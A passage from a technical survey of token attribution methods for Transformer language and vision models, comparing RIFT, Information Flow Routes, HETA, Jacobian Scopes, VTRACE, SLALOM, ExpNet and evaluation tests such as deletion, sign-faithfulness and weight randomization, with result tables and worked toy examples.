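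| Task | Agreement of replacements | RIFT | Rollout | Attention flow | Closeness to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one fact | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.08 | −0.11 |
| Combine two facts | 0.84 | 0.68 | −0.03 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Recall the first of two values | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| SQuAD | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.14 | −0.15 |

Attention flow does especially badly. In 383 of 384 prompts for the Qwen3 models, it ranked the 12 tokens exactly from earliest to latest, regardless of what the tokens were.

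RIFT is also fast. Once the model has produced its answer, scoring every token of a prompt takes 0.9 to 3.4 milliseconds on one processor thread. By comparison, replacing every token of a SQuAD prompt took 4.4 seconds on Qwen3 and 11.4 seconds on Llama.

The best route is usually simple. In at least 94% of prompts, the route for the token that holds the answer stayed in place and then jumped once to the last position. A much simpler score, the largest attention weight from the last position in any layer, was therefore only 0.03 to 0.20 behind RIFT. Much of the correlation comes from separating the relevant facts from filler. Among the remaining tokens of the synthetic prompts, the correlation fell to between 0.19 and 0.33.

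RIFT has the same limitations as raw attention. Its scores are never negative, and they are the same for every candidate next token. The prompts had at most 307 tokens and every answer was a single token, so the results provide little evidence about long documents or long answers.

### Information Flow Routes

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) also uses a single forward pass and no gradients. It starts at the last position and works backward, building a graph of the attention heads, feed-forward networks and skip connections that mattered most. It uses ALTI's rule to give each link a share of the credit, based on how close the link's contribution is to the sum it is part of. Ferrando and Voita applied the method to Llama 2, mainly to find which components a prediction uses. Chen and colleagues point out that its token scores are never negative and don't depend on the target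 token.

The method has had mixed results as a token attribution. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested it on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. In the first test, they set the embeddings of the top-scored tokens to zero, and in the second, they kept only those tokens. They measured the area under the curve of the correct token's probability in each test and subtracted the first area from the second, so a higher result is better.

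| Method | Known facts | SQuAD | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Information Flow Routes | −4.27 | 12.35 | −0.51 |
| Rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Attention from the last token, averaged over layers | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

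Information Flow Routes did worse than a random order on two of the three datasets. Layer-wise Target Propagation, the new method in this comparison, sends the target token's output vector backward through a linearized model and needs one forward and one backward pass. It did best on all three datasets, though plain attention from the last token came close on SQuAD. This agrees with Jin and colleagues' finding that direct attention to the answer is informative, but that combining all routes can hide this information.

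### Attention flow with gradients

*Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) changes the capacities in Abnar and Zuidema's attention flow. One version uses GAE's gradient-weighted map, so its scores depend on the output being explained.

They also solve a general problem with maximum flow, which is that different flows can be equally large. In the two-layer "good" and "dull" example, the second layer can carry 0.22 from the position of [CLS] and 0.10 from the position of "good". Each position could have received its whole amount from the [CLS] token or from the word "good", so the word could score anything from 0 to 0.32 without changing the total flow.

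Azarkhalili and Libbrecht show that such ties are frequent in practice. To get a single solution, they add a logarithmic penalty, called a barrier, that grows as the flow through a link approaches zero or the link's capacity. They prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values, a standard way to divide a total fairly among contributors. Here the scores divide the total flow (0.32), not the logit (0.94).

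Unlike the original attention flow, the published algorithm takes the capacities directly from the gradient-weighted map and doesn't add an identity matrix. It therefore has no separate link for information that stays at the same position through the skip connection.

The experiments cover text classification, where one version did best in most settings. The software supports only encoder models such as BERT. It is an open question whether gradients would remove the strong position bias that Jin and colleagues found in ordinary attention flow. Slow running time is another obstacle, since ordinary flow took about 73 seconds per SQuAD prompt in their test, although it solves a separate problem for each token and the generalized version solves only one.

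### HETA: attention, curvature and masking

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, designed their method specifically for text generators. It multiplies one factor by a weighted sum of two others:

$$\text{HETA}_i = M_i \left( \beta S_i + \gamma I_i \right)$$

The first factor, M, combines a rollout score for routes that end at the target position with the length of token i's transformed value vectors, summed over all heads and layers. S measures curvature, using the matrix H of second derivatives of the target's log-probability. That matrix is far too large to compute in full, so HETA multiplies it by random vectors $r_k$ of +1s and −1s that are nonzero only for token i, and measures the part of each result that belongs to token i:

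$$S_i \approx \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \left\lVert (H r_k)_i \right\rVert_1$$

The last term, I, measures how much masking token i changes the prediction. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted distributions with and without the token. The weights β and γ both default to 0.5.

Pramanik and colleagues add second derivatives to deal with saturation. Their example is log(1 + eᶻ), which is almost flat when z is very negative. But its second derivative also vanishes there, and at z = −10 both derivatives are about 0.00005. Only the masking term addresses this kind of saturation. The curvature term also does not depend on a token's present value. In the one-layer example, it would rank "dull" below "good" because it depends on the square of each word's derivative (0.3 for "dull" and 0.5 for "good"), not on the word's features.

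HETA was tested on Qwen2.5 3B, GPT-J 6B, Phi-3 14B and Llama 3.1 70B. The table shows results for GPT-J on texts that separate related words with distracting sentences. The Soft-NC column is a test that partly masks every token by an amount that depends on its score, and the other two columns are deletion tests. ReAGent replaces tokens and measures the effect, and GiLOT is another attribution method for text generators.

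| Method | Soft-NC | Area between deletion curves | AOPC, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.87 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Rollout | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| ReAGent | 1.68 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| GiLOT | not reported | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| HETA | 10.3 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

HETA's score is more than five times as high as any other method's in the first column, but only slightly higher in the last. A standard deletion test therefore supports only a modest improvement.

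Two other results don't fit the paper's definitions. One test adds up the normalized scores of relevant words and subtracts the scores of words in an unrelated passage. HETA's scores are nonnegative and sum to 1, so the difference can't exceed 1, yet the paper reports 4.80 for GPT-J and 5.10 for Llama.

The reported running time is also implausible. HETA reportedly takes 455 seconds to process 1,000 texts of 512 tokens with GPT-J on a single A100 chip. Masking every token separately would require 512,000 forward passes, or more than 1,100 per second, but this chip could run at most about 100 per second, even if it reused the computation for earlier tokens. The complete method must therefore take much longer than reported, and its running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens in the answer.

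### Jacobian Scopes: one token or the whole distribution

The gradient methods so far explain one logit or probability. A generator often has several good continuations, and explaining only one of them may miss words that influenced the choice. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, therefore let the user choose what to explain. If y is the last position's final feature vector after normalization and $x_i$ is the embedding of input token i, the score is

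$$R_i = \left\lVert v^{\top} \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert_2$$

The vector v selects a property of the output. Semantic Scope uses the output vector w of one token, so the score is the length of the gradient of that token's logit. Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change in y alters the whole predicted distribution most. This direction is the leading eigenvector of

$$F = W^{\top} \left( \text{diag}(p) - p p^{\top} \right) W$$

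where W holds the output vectors of all tokens and p their probabilities. If only two tokens are possible, F reduces to $p_1 p_2 (w_1 - w_2)(w_1 - w_2)^{\top}$ and the direction is $w_1 - w_2$. Fisher Scope then explains the difference between the two logits, as Cui and colleagues recommended for image classifiers, without requiring the user to choose the second token.

Temperature Scope uses the direction of y itself and scores tokens by how much they affect the length of y, because a longer y makes the distribution more sharply peaked. In models with RMS normalization, such as Llama, the length of y can change only because the learned scale γ differs between components. If γ were the same for every component, every token would score zero.

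Liu and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They set the embeddings of the top-scored 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens to zero and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct next token. In one dataset, the model must predict the last word of a passage, and the other contains German texts with English translations. The best Scope method beat the better of gradient times input and integrated gradients in 11 of 12 cases, and 10 of those leads were statistically significant. The leads were small, between 0.02 and 0.16 on a measure where Fisher Scope scored between 0.80 and 1.81. The exception was translation with Gemma 3 4B, where integrated gradients scored 1.34 and the best Scope method scored 1.20.

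Fisher and Temperature Scopes mostly did better than Semantic Scope, even though the test measures the probability of one token and only Semantic Scope uses that token. All three scores are vector lengths, which are never negative, so they can't show whether a token supports or opposes the prediction.

Each Scope needs one backward pass, which in one example took 0.027 seconds on a single graphics card, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward pass. Jacobian Scopes are therefore much easier than HETA to apply to long texts.

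### Following evidence through generated reasoning

The copied-number problem is much worse in models that reason before answering, because hundreds of generated tokens can come between the evidence and the answer. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models that read an image and a question. In one example, the important evidence was a police officer's cap. Direct attribution ranked it 164th of 176 image patches. Following the strongest path through the reasoning ranked it 51st, and adding up all paths ranked it second.

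Their method, VTRACE, first computes a direct weight $W_{ij}$ from every token i to every later token j. The weight measures how well token i's transformed value vector, scaled by attention, aligns with the attention update at j. Before this step, VTRACE subtracts the average vector of all image tokens or all text tokens, so that only what distinguishes a token from others of its kind counts. It keeps positive weights, averages over layers and divides by the largest weight. It then adds up all paths through intermediate tokens:

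$$R = \gamma W + \gamma^2 W^2 + \gamma^3 W^3 + \dots = (I - \gamma W)^{-1} - I$$

Tokens influence only later tokens, so the series ends and the formula is exact. The factor γ sets how much longer paths count.

The ranking of tokens can depend on γ. Suppose an image patch has a weight of 0.1 to the answer and 0.5 to a reasoning word, which has a weight of 1 to the answer. A word in the question has a weight of 0.4 to the answer and none to the reasoning word. With γ = 1, the patch scores 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6 and ranks above the question word, which scores 0.4. With γ = 0.5, the patch scores 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5² × 0.5 × 1 = 0.175 and falls below the question word, which scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

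The last step puts image and text scores on the same scale. VTRACE masks the whole image, the whole text and then both, and measures how much the response's log-probability falls each time. It then divides the fall from masking both between the image and the text. If the falls are 2, 3 and 6, the image gets (2 + 6 − 3)/2 = 2.5 and the text gets 3.5.

Yuan and colleagues tested VTRACE on Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on MMStar, a set of visual questions. FlashTrace is an earlier method that follows attribution back through a limited number of reasoning steps.

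| Method | Insertion, image only (higher is better) | Deletion, image only (lower is better) | Insertion, image and text | Deletion, image and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HETA | 0.497 | 0.463 | 0.489 | 0.245 |
| Rollout | 0.539 | 0.439 | 0.501 | 0.273 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.539 | 0.409 | 0.507 | 0.222 |
| AttnLRP | 0.563 | 0.384 | 0.529 | 0.219 |
| FlashTrace | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.554 | 0.204 |
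| VTRACE | 0.600 | 0.352 | 0.581 | 0.180 |

VTRACE uses masking to set the balance between image and text, which gives it an advantage in the combined test. This balance can't affect the order of the patches within the image, so the image-only results are better evidence for VTRACE's other steps. HETA did worse than rollout in three of the four columns, whereas Pramanik and colleagues reported a large lead for HETA.

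The test removes parts of the prompt but keeps the model's original reasoning. Removing the cap can make that reasoning less likely, but the model doesn't write new reasoning, which could lead to a different answer. The test therefore misses any effect the prompt has on the answer by changing which words the model writes in its reasoning.

Yuan and colleagues add up all paths through successive tokens of a response, whereas Jin and colleagues added paths through the layers for a single prediction, so their results may not conflict. But the same danger exists in both cases. Each additional token between a source and the answer doubles the number of possible paths, which favors early tokens. A small γ limits this advantage but also loses evidence that takes many steps to reach the answer.

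### Model size and access

RIFT and Jacobian Scopes were tested on models with up to 4 billion parameters, and VTRACE's main results come from an 8-billion-parameter model. HETA was tested on models with up to 70 billion, but those results have the problems described above. The study by Herasimchyk and colleagues includes the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, but that model dates from 2022, and they measured average position profiles rather than individual explanations.

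Architecture may matter as much as size. Liu and colleagues suspect that integrated gradients performed best on Gemma 3 because most of its layers attend only to nearby tokens, which changes the paths gradients can take.

All these methods need a model's weights or internal features, so outside researchers can't apply them to models that companies offer only through an online service. If the service reports output probabilities, researchers can still replace words and observe how those probabilities change, but this takes at least one run per token.

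## How can one tell whether the scores are right?

Nobody knows the true scores for a real model, so every test compares a method's scores with something else. Some tests check whether the scores predict how the output changes when tokens are missing. Others check whether the scores match what people consider important, or whether they add up to the output. A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on the others.

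### Effect, agreement and completeness

Scores can be complete without explaining anything. In the one-layer example with "good" and "dull", giving each of the three tokens a third of the logit (0.37) is complete but gives no information about the words. Sarpong and Commey describe completeness as a theorem about a method, which holds for every dataset and model. It therefore can't show that a method works well on a particular model. LibraGrad's correction made gradient times input complete, but the corrected method still ranked image patches worse than raw attention did.

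Agreement with people measures how plausible the scores are. Suppose a classifier has learned to ignore adjectives and label a review positive if it mentions a certain director. Faithful scores would highlight the director's name, while human readers would mark the word "good". A method that highlights "good" would agree with the readers and hide the fault an auditor is looking for.

Tests of how removing a token changes the output come closest to measuring faithfulness, but they need a definition of a missing token. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two definitions, one that replaces the token with a reference value and one that averages the output over realistic inputs that share the remaining tokens. The two agree only if the tokens are statistically independent, which words in a sentence are not. Sarpong and Commey also cite a proof that no attribution method can meet all of a small set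 of reasonable requirements, so methods would still disagree to some extent even with perfect tests.

### Problems with deletion tests

Averaging over realistic replacements for the removed tokens would avoid testing the classifier on damaged texts, but it requires a good language model. Retraining the classifier on texts with gaps also helps, but the classifier being tested is then different from the one the scores explain.

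Mihaila (2026) adds in *Learning to Explain* that models can compensate for missing evidence. If a review contains both "good" and "excellent", deleting either word may barely change the prediction, even though the model uses both.

The choice of replacement can also change which ranking counts as correct. In the one-layer example, setting a word's value to zero changes y more for "dull" (0.6) than for "good" (0.5), but deleting the word and redistributing its attention changes y by 0.9 for either word. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022; a different team from the one behind Jacobian Scopes) averages its results over three kinds of removal: deleting the token, setting the attention it receives to zero, and replacing it with a mask token. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one choice, but it also hides cases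 where the three disagree.

The possible range of AOPC, the average fall in the predicted class's probability, also depends on the model. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) demonstrates this with toy models, and the one-layer example shows it too. With fixed attention weights, removing "good" first and then "dull" gives an average fall of 0.043, and the opposite order gives −0.057. No method can score outside these limits. Tripling all the logits would leave the model's decisions unchanged, but the limits would become 0.049 and −0.019, so the worst possible ranking would score higher than before.

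*Normalized AOPC* makes scores comparable between models by rescaling each one using the lowest and highest values the model can reach. This leaves the order of methods within one model unchanged. Finding the exact limits takes a lot of computation, since a text of 20 tokens has about a million subsets to run through the model. Few papers normalize their scores, so a difference in AOPC between two versions of BERT is weak evidence about the attribution methods.

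### What one score per token cannot express

Deleting words from the one-layer example gives four possible inputs. An additive model assigns a fixed number to each word and adds up the numbers for the words present. The table compares the true logits with the predictions of the best-fitting additive model.

| Words after [CLS] | y | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| good, dull | 1.1 | 0.875 |
| good | 2.0 | 2.225 |
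| dull | 0.2 | 0.425 |
| none | 2.0 | 1.775 |

The additive model is off by 0.225 in every case. It gives "good" a score of 0.45 and "dull" −1.35, but "good" actually adds 0.9 when "dull" is present and nothing when it is absent, and no single score can represent both effects. The effect varies because "good" has the same value as [CLS], so it raises the logit only by drawing attention away from "dull". The gradient-times-input scores of 0.5 and −0.6 have the same limitation. They imply that removing both words would raise y by 0.1, but y actually rises by 0.9.

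Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, prove that the problem is general. They consider a text that repeats one token. Every copy has the same value vector, and a weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, so the output is the same for one copy or ten. An additive model would have to add the token's weight for each copy. The proof covers any number of layers but leaves out position vectors, which could in principle make the output depend on the text's length.

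A fixed [CLS] token reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. In the example, the first "dull" after [CLS] lowers y by 1.8, the second by 0.45 and the third by 0.20, and y never falls below −1, however many copies are added.

Leemann and colleagues trained standard Transformers on artificial texts made from 10 words to see whether position vectors help in practice. Each word had a fixed weight, and the sum of the weights determined the odds of the label. Simple fully connected networks learned this rule fairly well. The Transformers gave almost the same output no matter how often the word "perfect" appeared, and adding layers didn't help.

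The theorem is about a function that must be additive for all texts, whereas an attribution explains only one text. Additive scores can still describe small changes to that text, or changes that don't affect the attention weights. They become unreliable when a user takes a score of 0.5 to mean that deleting the word will lower the logit by 0.5.

Leemann and colleagues propose giving each token two scores, a value $v_i$ and an importance $s_i$. Their model, SLALOM, predicts the logit as

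$$y = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where the sums include only the tokens that are present. SLALOM fits the one-layer example perfectly. The importance scores are the logarithms of the attention weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the values are 2 for [CLS], 2 for "good" and −1 for "dull". (Each is 1 higher than the original value to account for the skip connection.) These six numbers reproduce all four logits in the table.

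On real models, SLALOM predicted the output after up to 10 random tokens were removed with as much as 70% less error than the next-best method. The second score made no difference for ranking tokens. In a deletion test on film reviews, where lower is better, a single score derived from SLALOM averaged 0.032 across BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from many runs with missing tokens, also averaged 0.032, while LRP averaged 0.041 and integrated gradients 0.502. This measure is called AOPC, but in the AttCAT paper a higher AOPC is better.

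The single score is the product $v_i e^{s_i}$, which Leemann and colleagues present as proportional to the derivative of y when a token is gradually removed. Differentiating their formula gives $\alpha_i (v_i - y)$, so the two match only when y is zero. In the example, the product ranks "good" first (1.0 compared with −0.3), but the derivative ranks "dull" first (−0.63 compared with 0.45).

### Does the sign match the effect?

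Most deletion tests reward a good order and ignore the sign of the scores. Liu and colleagues' faithfulness violation test checks the sign. It takes the token $x^*$ with the largest absolute score, removes it, and measures the fall in the probability of the predicted class:

$$\Delta C = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus x^*)$$

The explanation fails if the score and ΔC have opposite signs, for example if the token has a positive score but the model becomes more confident without it.

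The test covered nine methods on six tasks, including sentiment analysis, question answering and questions about images. Most methods often got the sign wrong. Raw attention was worst, and methods that multiply attention by its gradient did much better. Four common measures, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, did not reveal these errors. Only two of the eight models were Transformers, and both answered questions about images, so the evidence for Transformers is limited to that kind of task. The other models added attention to recurrent or convolutional networks, or to image features.

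A method can pass the test for the wrong reason. If we ignore [CLS] in the one-layer example, gradient times input picks "dull" with a score of −0.6 and passes. The length of the weighted value vector also correctly picks "dull", but it fails because its score is +0.6. Raw attention passes because it wrongly picks "good". GAE also picks "good" and passes, but it gives "dull" a score of zero, so it doesn't show that the word opposes the prediction. The test should therefore accompany a ranking test.

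### Should different classes have different explanations?

Qiang and colleagues treated low rank correlations between classes as evidence for AttCAT because they expected the tokens with the most impact on the predicted class to have the least impact on other classes.

Many models use the same evidence for different classes. When a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, the word "not" can strongly affect both logits. An image classifier may recognize two similar breeds of dog by the same fur and ears, and faithful maps for the two breeds should then be nearly identical. A method that produced unrelated maps would misrepresent the model but get a better "confidence" score.

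A fairer test would first measure how much each token affects each class, for example by masking it. If the measured effects on two classes have a correlation of 0.8, the scores for those classes should too, approximately. Brocki and colleagues come closer to this with CDAM's blurring test, and conclude that existing methods may not be sensitive enough to the class. Their photographs contain several different objects, so the correct maps for different classes should differ.

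### Randomizing the weights

A sanity check replaces some or all of a model's trained weights with random numbers and computes the scores again. If the scores hardly change, they can't depend much on what the model has learned.

Some methods fail a randomization test because of how they compute their scores. Rollout, for example, uses only the attention weights, so randomizing the final classifier leaves rollout's scores exactly the same, although the predictions become meaningless. A gradient of the logit passes through the classifier and normally changes when the classifier does.

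How a user displays the scores can affect the result. Suppose the classifier in the one-layer example multiplies the final feature by a random −0.4 instead of 1. Gradient times input changes from 1.2, 0.5 and −0.6 to −0.48, −0.20 and 0.24. Every sign is reversed, but a heatmap of absolute values scaled to a maximum of 1 would look the same. A real classifier combines hundreds of feature components, so randomizing it would usually change the heatmap too.

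Passing the check is only a minimum requirement, since a method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also pass. The check also does not protect against deliberate deception. Sarpong and Commey report that adversarial manipulation can produce arbitrary maps while barely changing the prediction, so a plausible map from an untrusted source is weak evidence about a model.

### Do rankings carry over to other vision models?

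The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 methods on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. It used eight models, including ResNet-50, which is a convolutional network, and a standard ViT. The other six were newer designs that restrict attention to parts of the image, mix it with convolutions or replace the softmax with a linear formula that needs less computation. The comparison doesn't include GAE or AttCAT.

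The first three columns of the table show how often the highest-scored pixel fell inside a box around the object. The last two columns, for ViT only, show the share of the total score inside the object's exact outline and how much the map changed after tiny changes to the image. EfficientViT uses linear attention. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered copies.

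| Method | Box, ResNet-50 | Box, ViT | Box, EfficientViT-B2 | Outline, ViT | Instability, ViT (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 2.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.90 | not tested | 1.11 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.94 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 17.18 |
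| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.90 | not tested | 1.68 |
| AttnLRP | not applicable | 0.83 | not applicable | not tested | 0.93 |
| Rollout | not applicable | 0.64 | not applicable | not tested | 0.09 |

The methods' rankings carried over poorly from one model to another. The average rank correlation between two models' orderings in the box test was 0.35, and only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. Grad-CAM went from joint first on ResNet-50 to last on EfficientViT-B2, where it did worse than a random point (0.61). Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to linear attention, which spreads information so evenly over the image that Grad-CAM's peak lands in the wrong place. The models also differ in size, so architecture may not explain every difference.

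The box test exaggerates success because the boxes are large and usually central. On Swin-B, a Transformer with attention limited to small windows, Grad-CAM's peak was always inside the box, but only 51% of its total score was inside the outline. None of the six methods that Nishankar and colleagues tested with outlines exceeded 60% on any model. In this test, VarGrad, which measures how much gradients vary under noise, matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight models, although Grad-CAM did much better in several of the box tests.

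Stability is no better as a sole criterion, because a uniform map would be perfectly stable. Rollout had the most stable maps on ViT, but they were nearly uniform. Measured stability also depends on the implementation. A second implementation of Grad-CAM, tested on 100 images, had an average instability of 0.27 on ViT, compared with 1.94 for the first.

The most surprising result was that faithfulness correlation, on which FocusViT had led with very low values, ranged only from −0.07 to 0.09 across all methods and models. A statistical test found no evidence of a difference between methods (p = 0.57). The settings probably explain much of this. Each trial altered 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, so the output may have changed too little to be informative. Nishankar and colleagues also took the absolute value of every score first, so a method that correctly gave a region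 a negative score appeared to predict the opposite of what happened. They limit their conclusion to these settings, which other papers often use.

### Learning the scores from human judgments

Mihaila's method, ExpNet, learns which attention patterns go with the words that people mark as important. For each token, it takes the attention weights from [CLS] to the token and from the token to [CLS] in each of the 12 heads of BERT's last layer, 24 weights in all. A network with 16 hidden units turns these weights into a probability that the token is important.

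The data come from film reviews (SST-2), ungrammatical sentences (CoLA) and hate speech (HateXplain). ExpNet trained on two of these tasks and explained predictions on the third. People marked the important words in all the test texts, but a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, marked most of the training texts for SST-2 and CoLA. The F1 scores in the table measure agreement with the human marks.

| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
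|---|---|---|---|
| Random marking | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.342 | 0.345 |
| LIME | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.290 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.234 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| AttCAT | 0.280 | 0.345 | 0.340 |
| GAE | 0.350 | 0.354 | 0.391 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet has the highest F1 score on every task. The ranking of the methods with fixed formulas depends on the task. Grad-CAM is the best of them on HateXplain but worse than random marking on SST-2. AttCAT scores below both GAE and raw attention on all three tasks, although it beat raw attention by a wide margin in the original deletion tests on film reviews.

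The CoLA column is of almost no use for judging the fixed methods. Mihaila had each method mark its 15 highest-scored words, the average number that the annotators marked in training, but the test sentences are so short that this covers nearly all the words. Several methods found every human mark with a precision of about 0.216, so the annotators marked at most 21.6% of the words. Marking every word would then give an F1 score of about 0.355, which is what most of the methods got. Random marking should not beat that figure, yet its reported score is 0.387. Mihaila probably calculated the random score on different tokens from the other scores.

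ExpNet, by contrast, determines how many words to mark. On SST-2 it marked almost three times as many as GAE, which lowered its precision (0.285 compared with 0.391) but raised its recall (0.660 compared with 0.316). ExpNet still ranked first on SST-2 by area under the ROC curve, which depends only on the order of the scores. On CoLA and HateXplain, some gradient-based methods did slightly better.

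ExpNet also shows that scores can agree with people's judgments without being faithful to the model. Half of its inputs are the weights of a token's attention to [CLS] in the last layer. These weights affect only that token's own final features, which the classifier doesn't use, so changing them wouldn't change the prediction. Yet on HateXplain, a version that used only these 12 weights scored 0.503, higher than the full method. The weights probably reflect which words earlier layers treated as offensive, but they can't show which words the prediction depended on.

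### Can the scores help another model?

*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) tests attributions by giving them to a second model. If the scores capture how a trained translation model (the teacher) connects a sentence to its translation, they should help an untrained model (the student) produce the same translation.

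Eight methods produced maps between source and target words, and these maps modified the students' attention in both training and testing. The students learned to translate into English from 220,000 sentence pairs for each source language (German, French and Arabic). Of four ways to combine a map with a student's attention scores, multiplying them generally worked best.

The table shows BLEU scores for German, with the maps applied by multiplication. In the first two columns, the maps modify the encoder's self-attention and the student has to reproduce human translations. The teacher is Marian in the first column and the larger mBART in the second. In the third, the student has to reproduce Marian's translations instead. The fourth is like the first, except that the maps modify the cross-attention from target to source words. GradientSHAP averages gradients at random points between the input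 and several references.

| Maps from | Human translation, Marian | Human translation, mBART | Marian's translation | Cross-attention, Marian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No maps | 25.8 | 26.1 | 54.6 | 25.8 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 39.0 | 75.4 | 25.6 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.8 | 51.4 | 74.2 | 24.7 |
| Gradient times input, last encoder layer | 37.7 | 32.2 | 70.0 | 28.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 28.8 | 67.3 | 28.5 |
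| Gradient times input | 33.7 | 28.2 | 66.5 | 26.1 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 24.9 | 59.7 | 21.8 |

In the encoder, attention and Value Zeroing were clearly best and GradientSHAP was worst. The order was similar for French and Arabic. In the cross-attention, two gradient methods did best, and attention and Value Zeroing lowered the score slightly.

The large gains don't mean that the students became better translators, because the teacher's maps depend on the finished translation and the student receives them before it starts translating. A map has one column per target token, so it can reveal how long the translation is and which source words each part draws on. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and use the BLEU scores only to compare methods. Random maps lowered the German score to 23.0 and diagonal ones to 21.6, so the content of the maps matters. But neither control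 contains information about the particular translation, so they can't show whether a method's maps help because they are good explanations or because they give away part of the answer.

The maps helped in the encoder's self-attention but rarely in cross-attention, which also fits the idea that they act as a hint. Cross-attention links target words to source words, as the maps do. The encoder's self-attention links source words only to each other, so a map's entries don't correspond to the connections they modify. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the maps rarely help in cross-attention because the student sometimes departs from the expected translation, and the map then no longer fits the words the student has written.

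The comparison also puts the gradient methods at a disadvantage. Their scores are vector lengths, so they have no sign, and most come from the first layer, whereas the attention and Value Zeroing maps average over all layers. Computing gradient times input at the last encoder layer instead raised the German score from 33.7 to 37.7.

To explain the ranking, Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another Transformer to reproduce each kind of map from the two sentences. The more accurately it identified the three highest-scored source words for each target word, the more the maps had helped the student, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.97 across methods. The test therefore seems to favor patterns that a Transformer can easily learn, which gives attention maps an advantage because a Transformer produced them. This may be why attention came near the top here, although it did worst in the test of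 signs.
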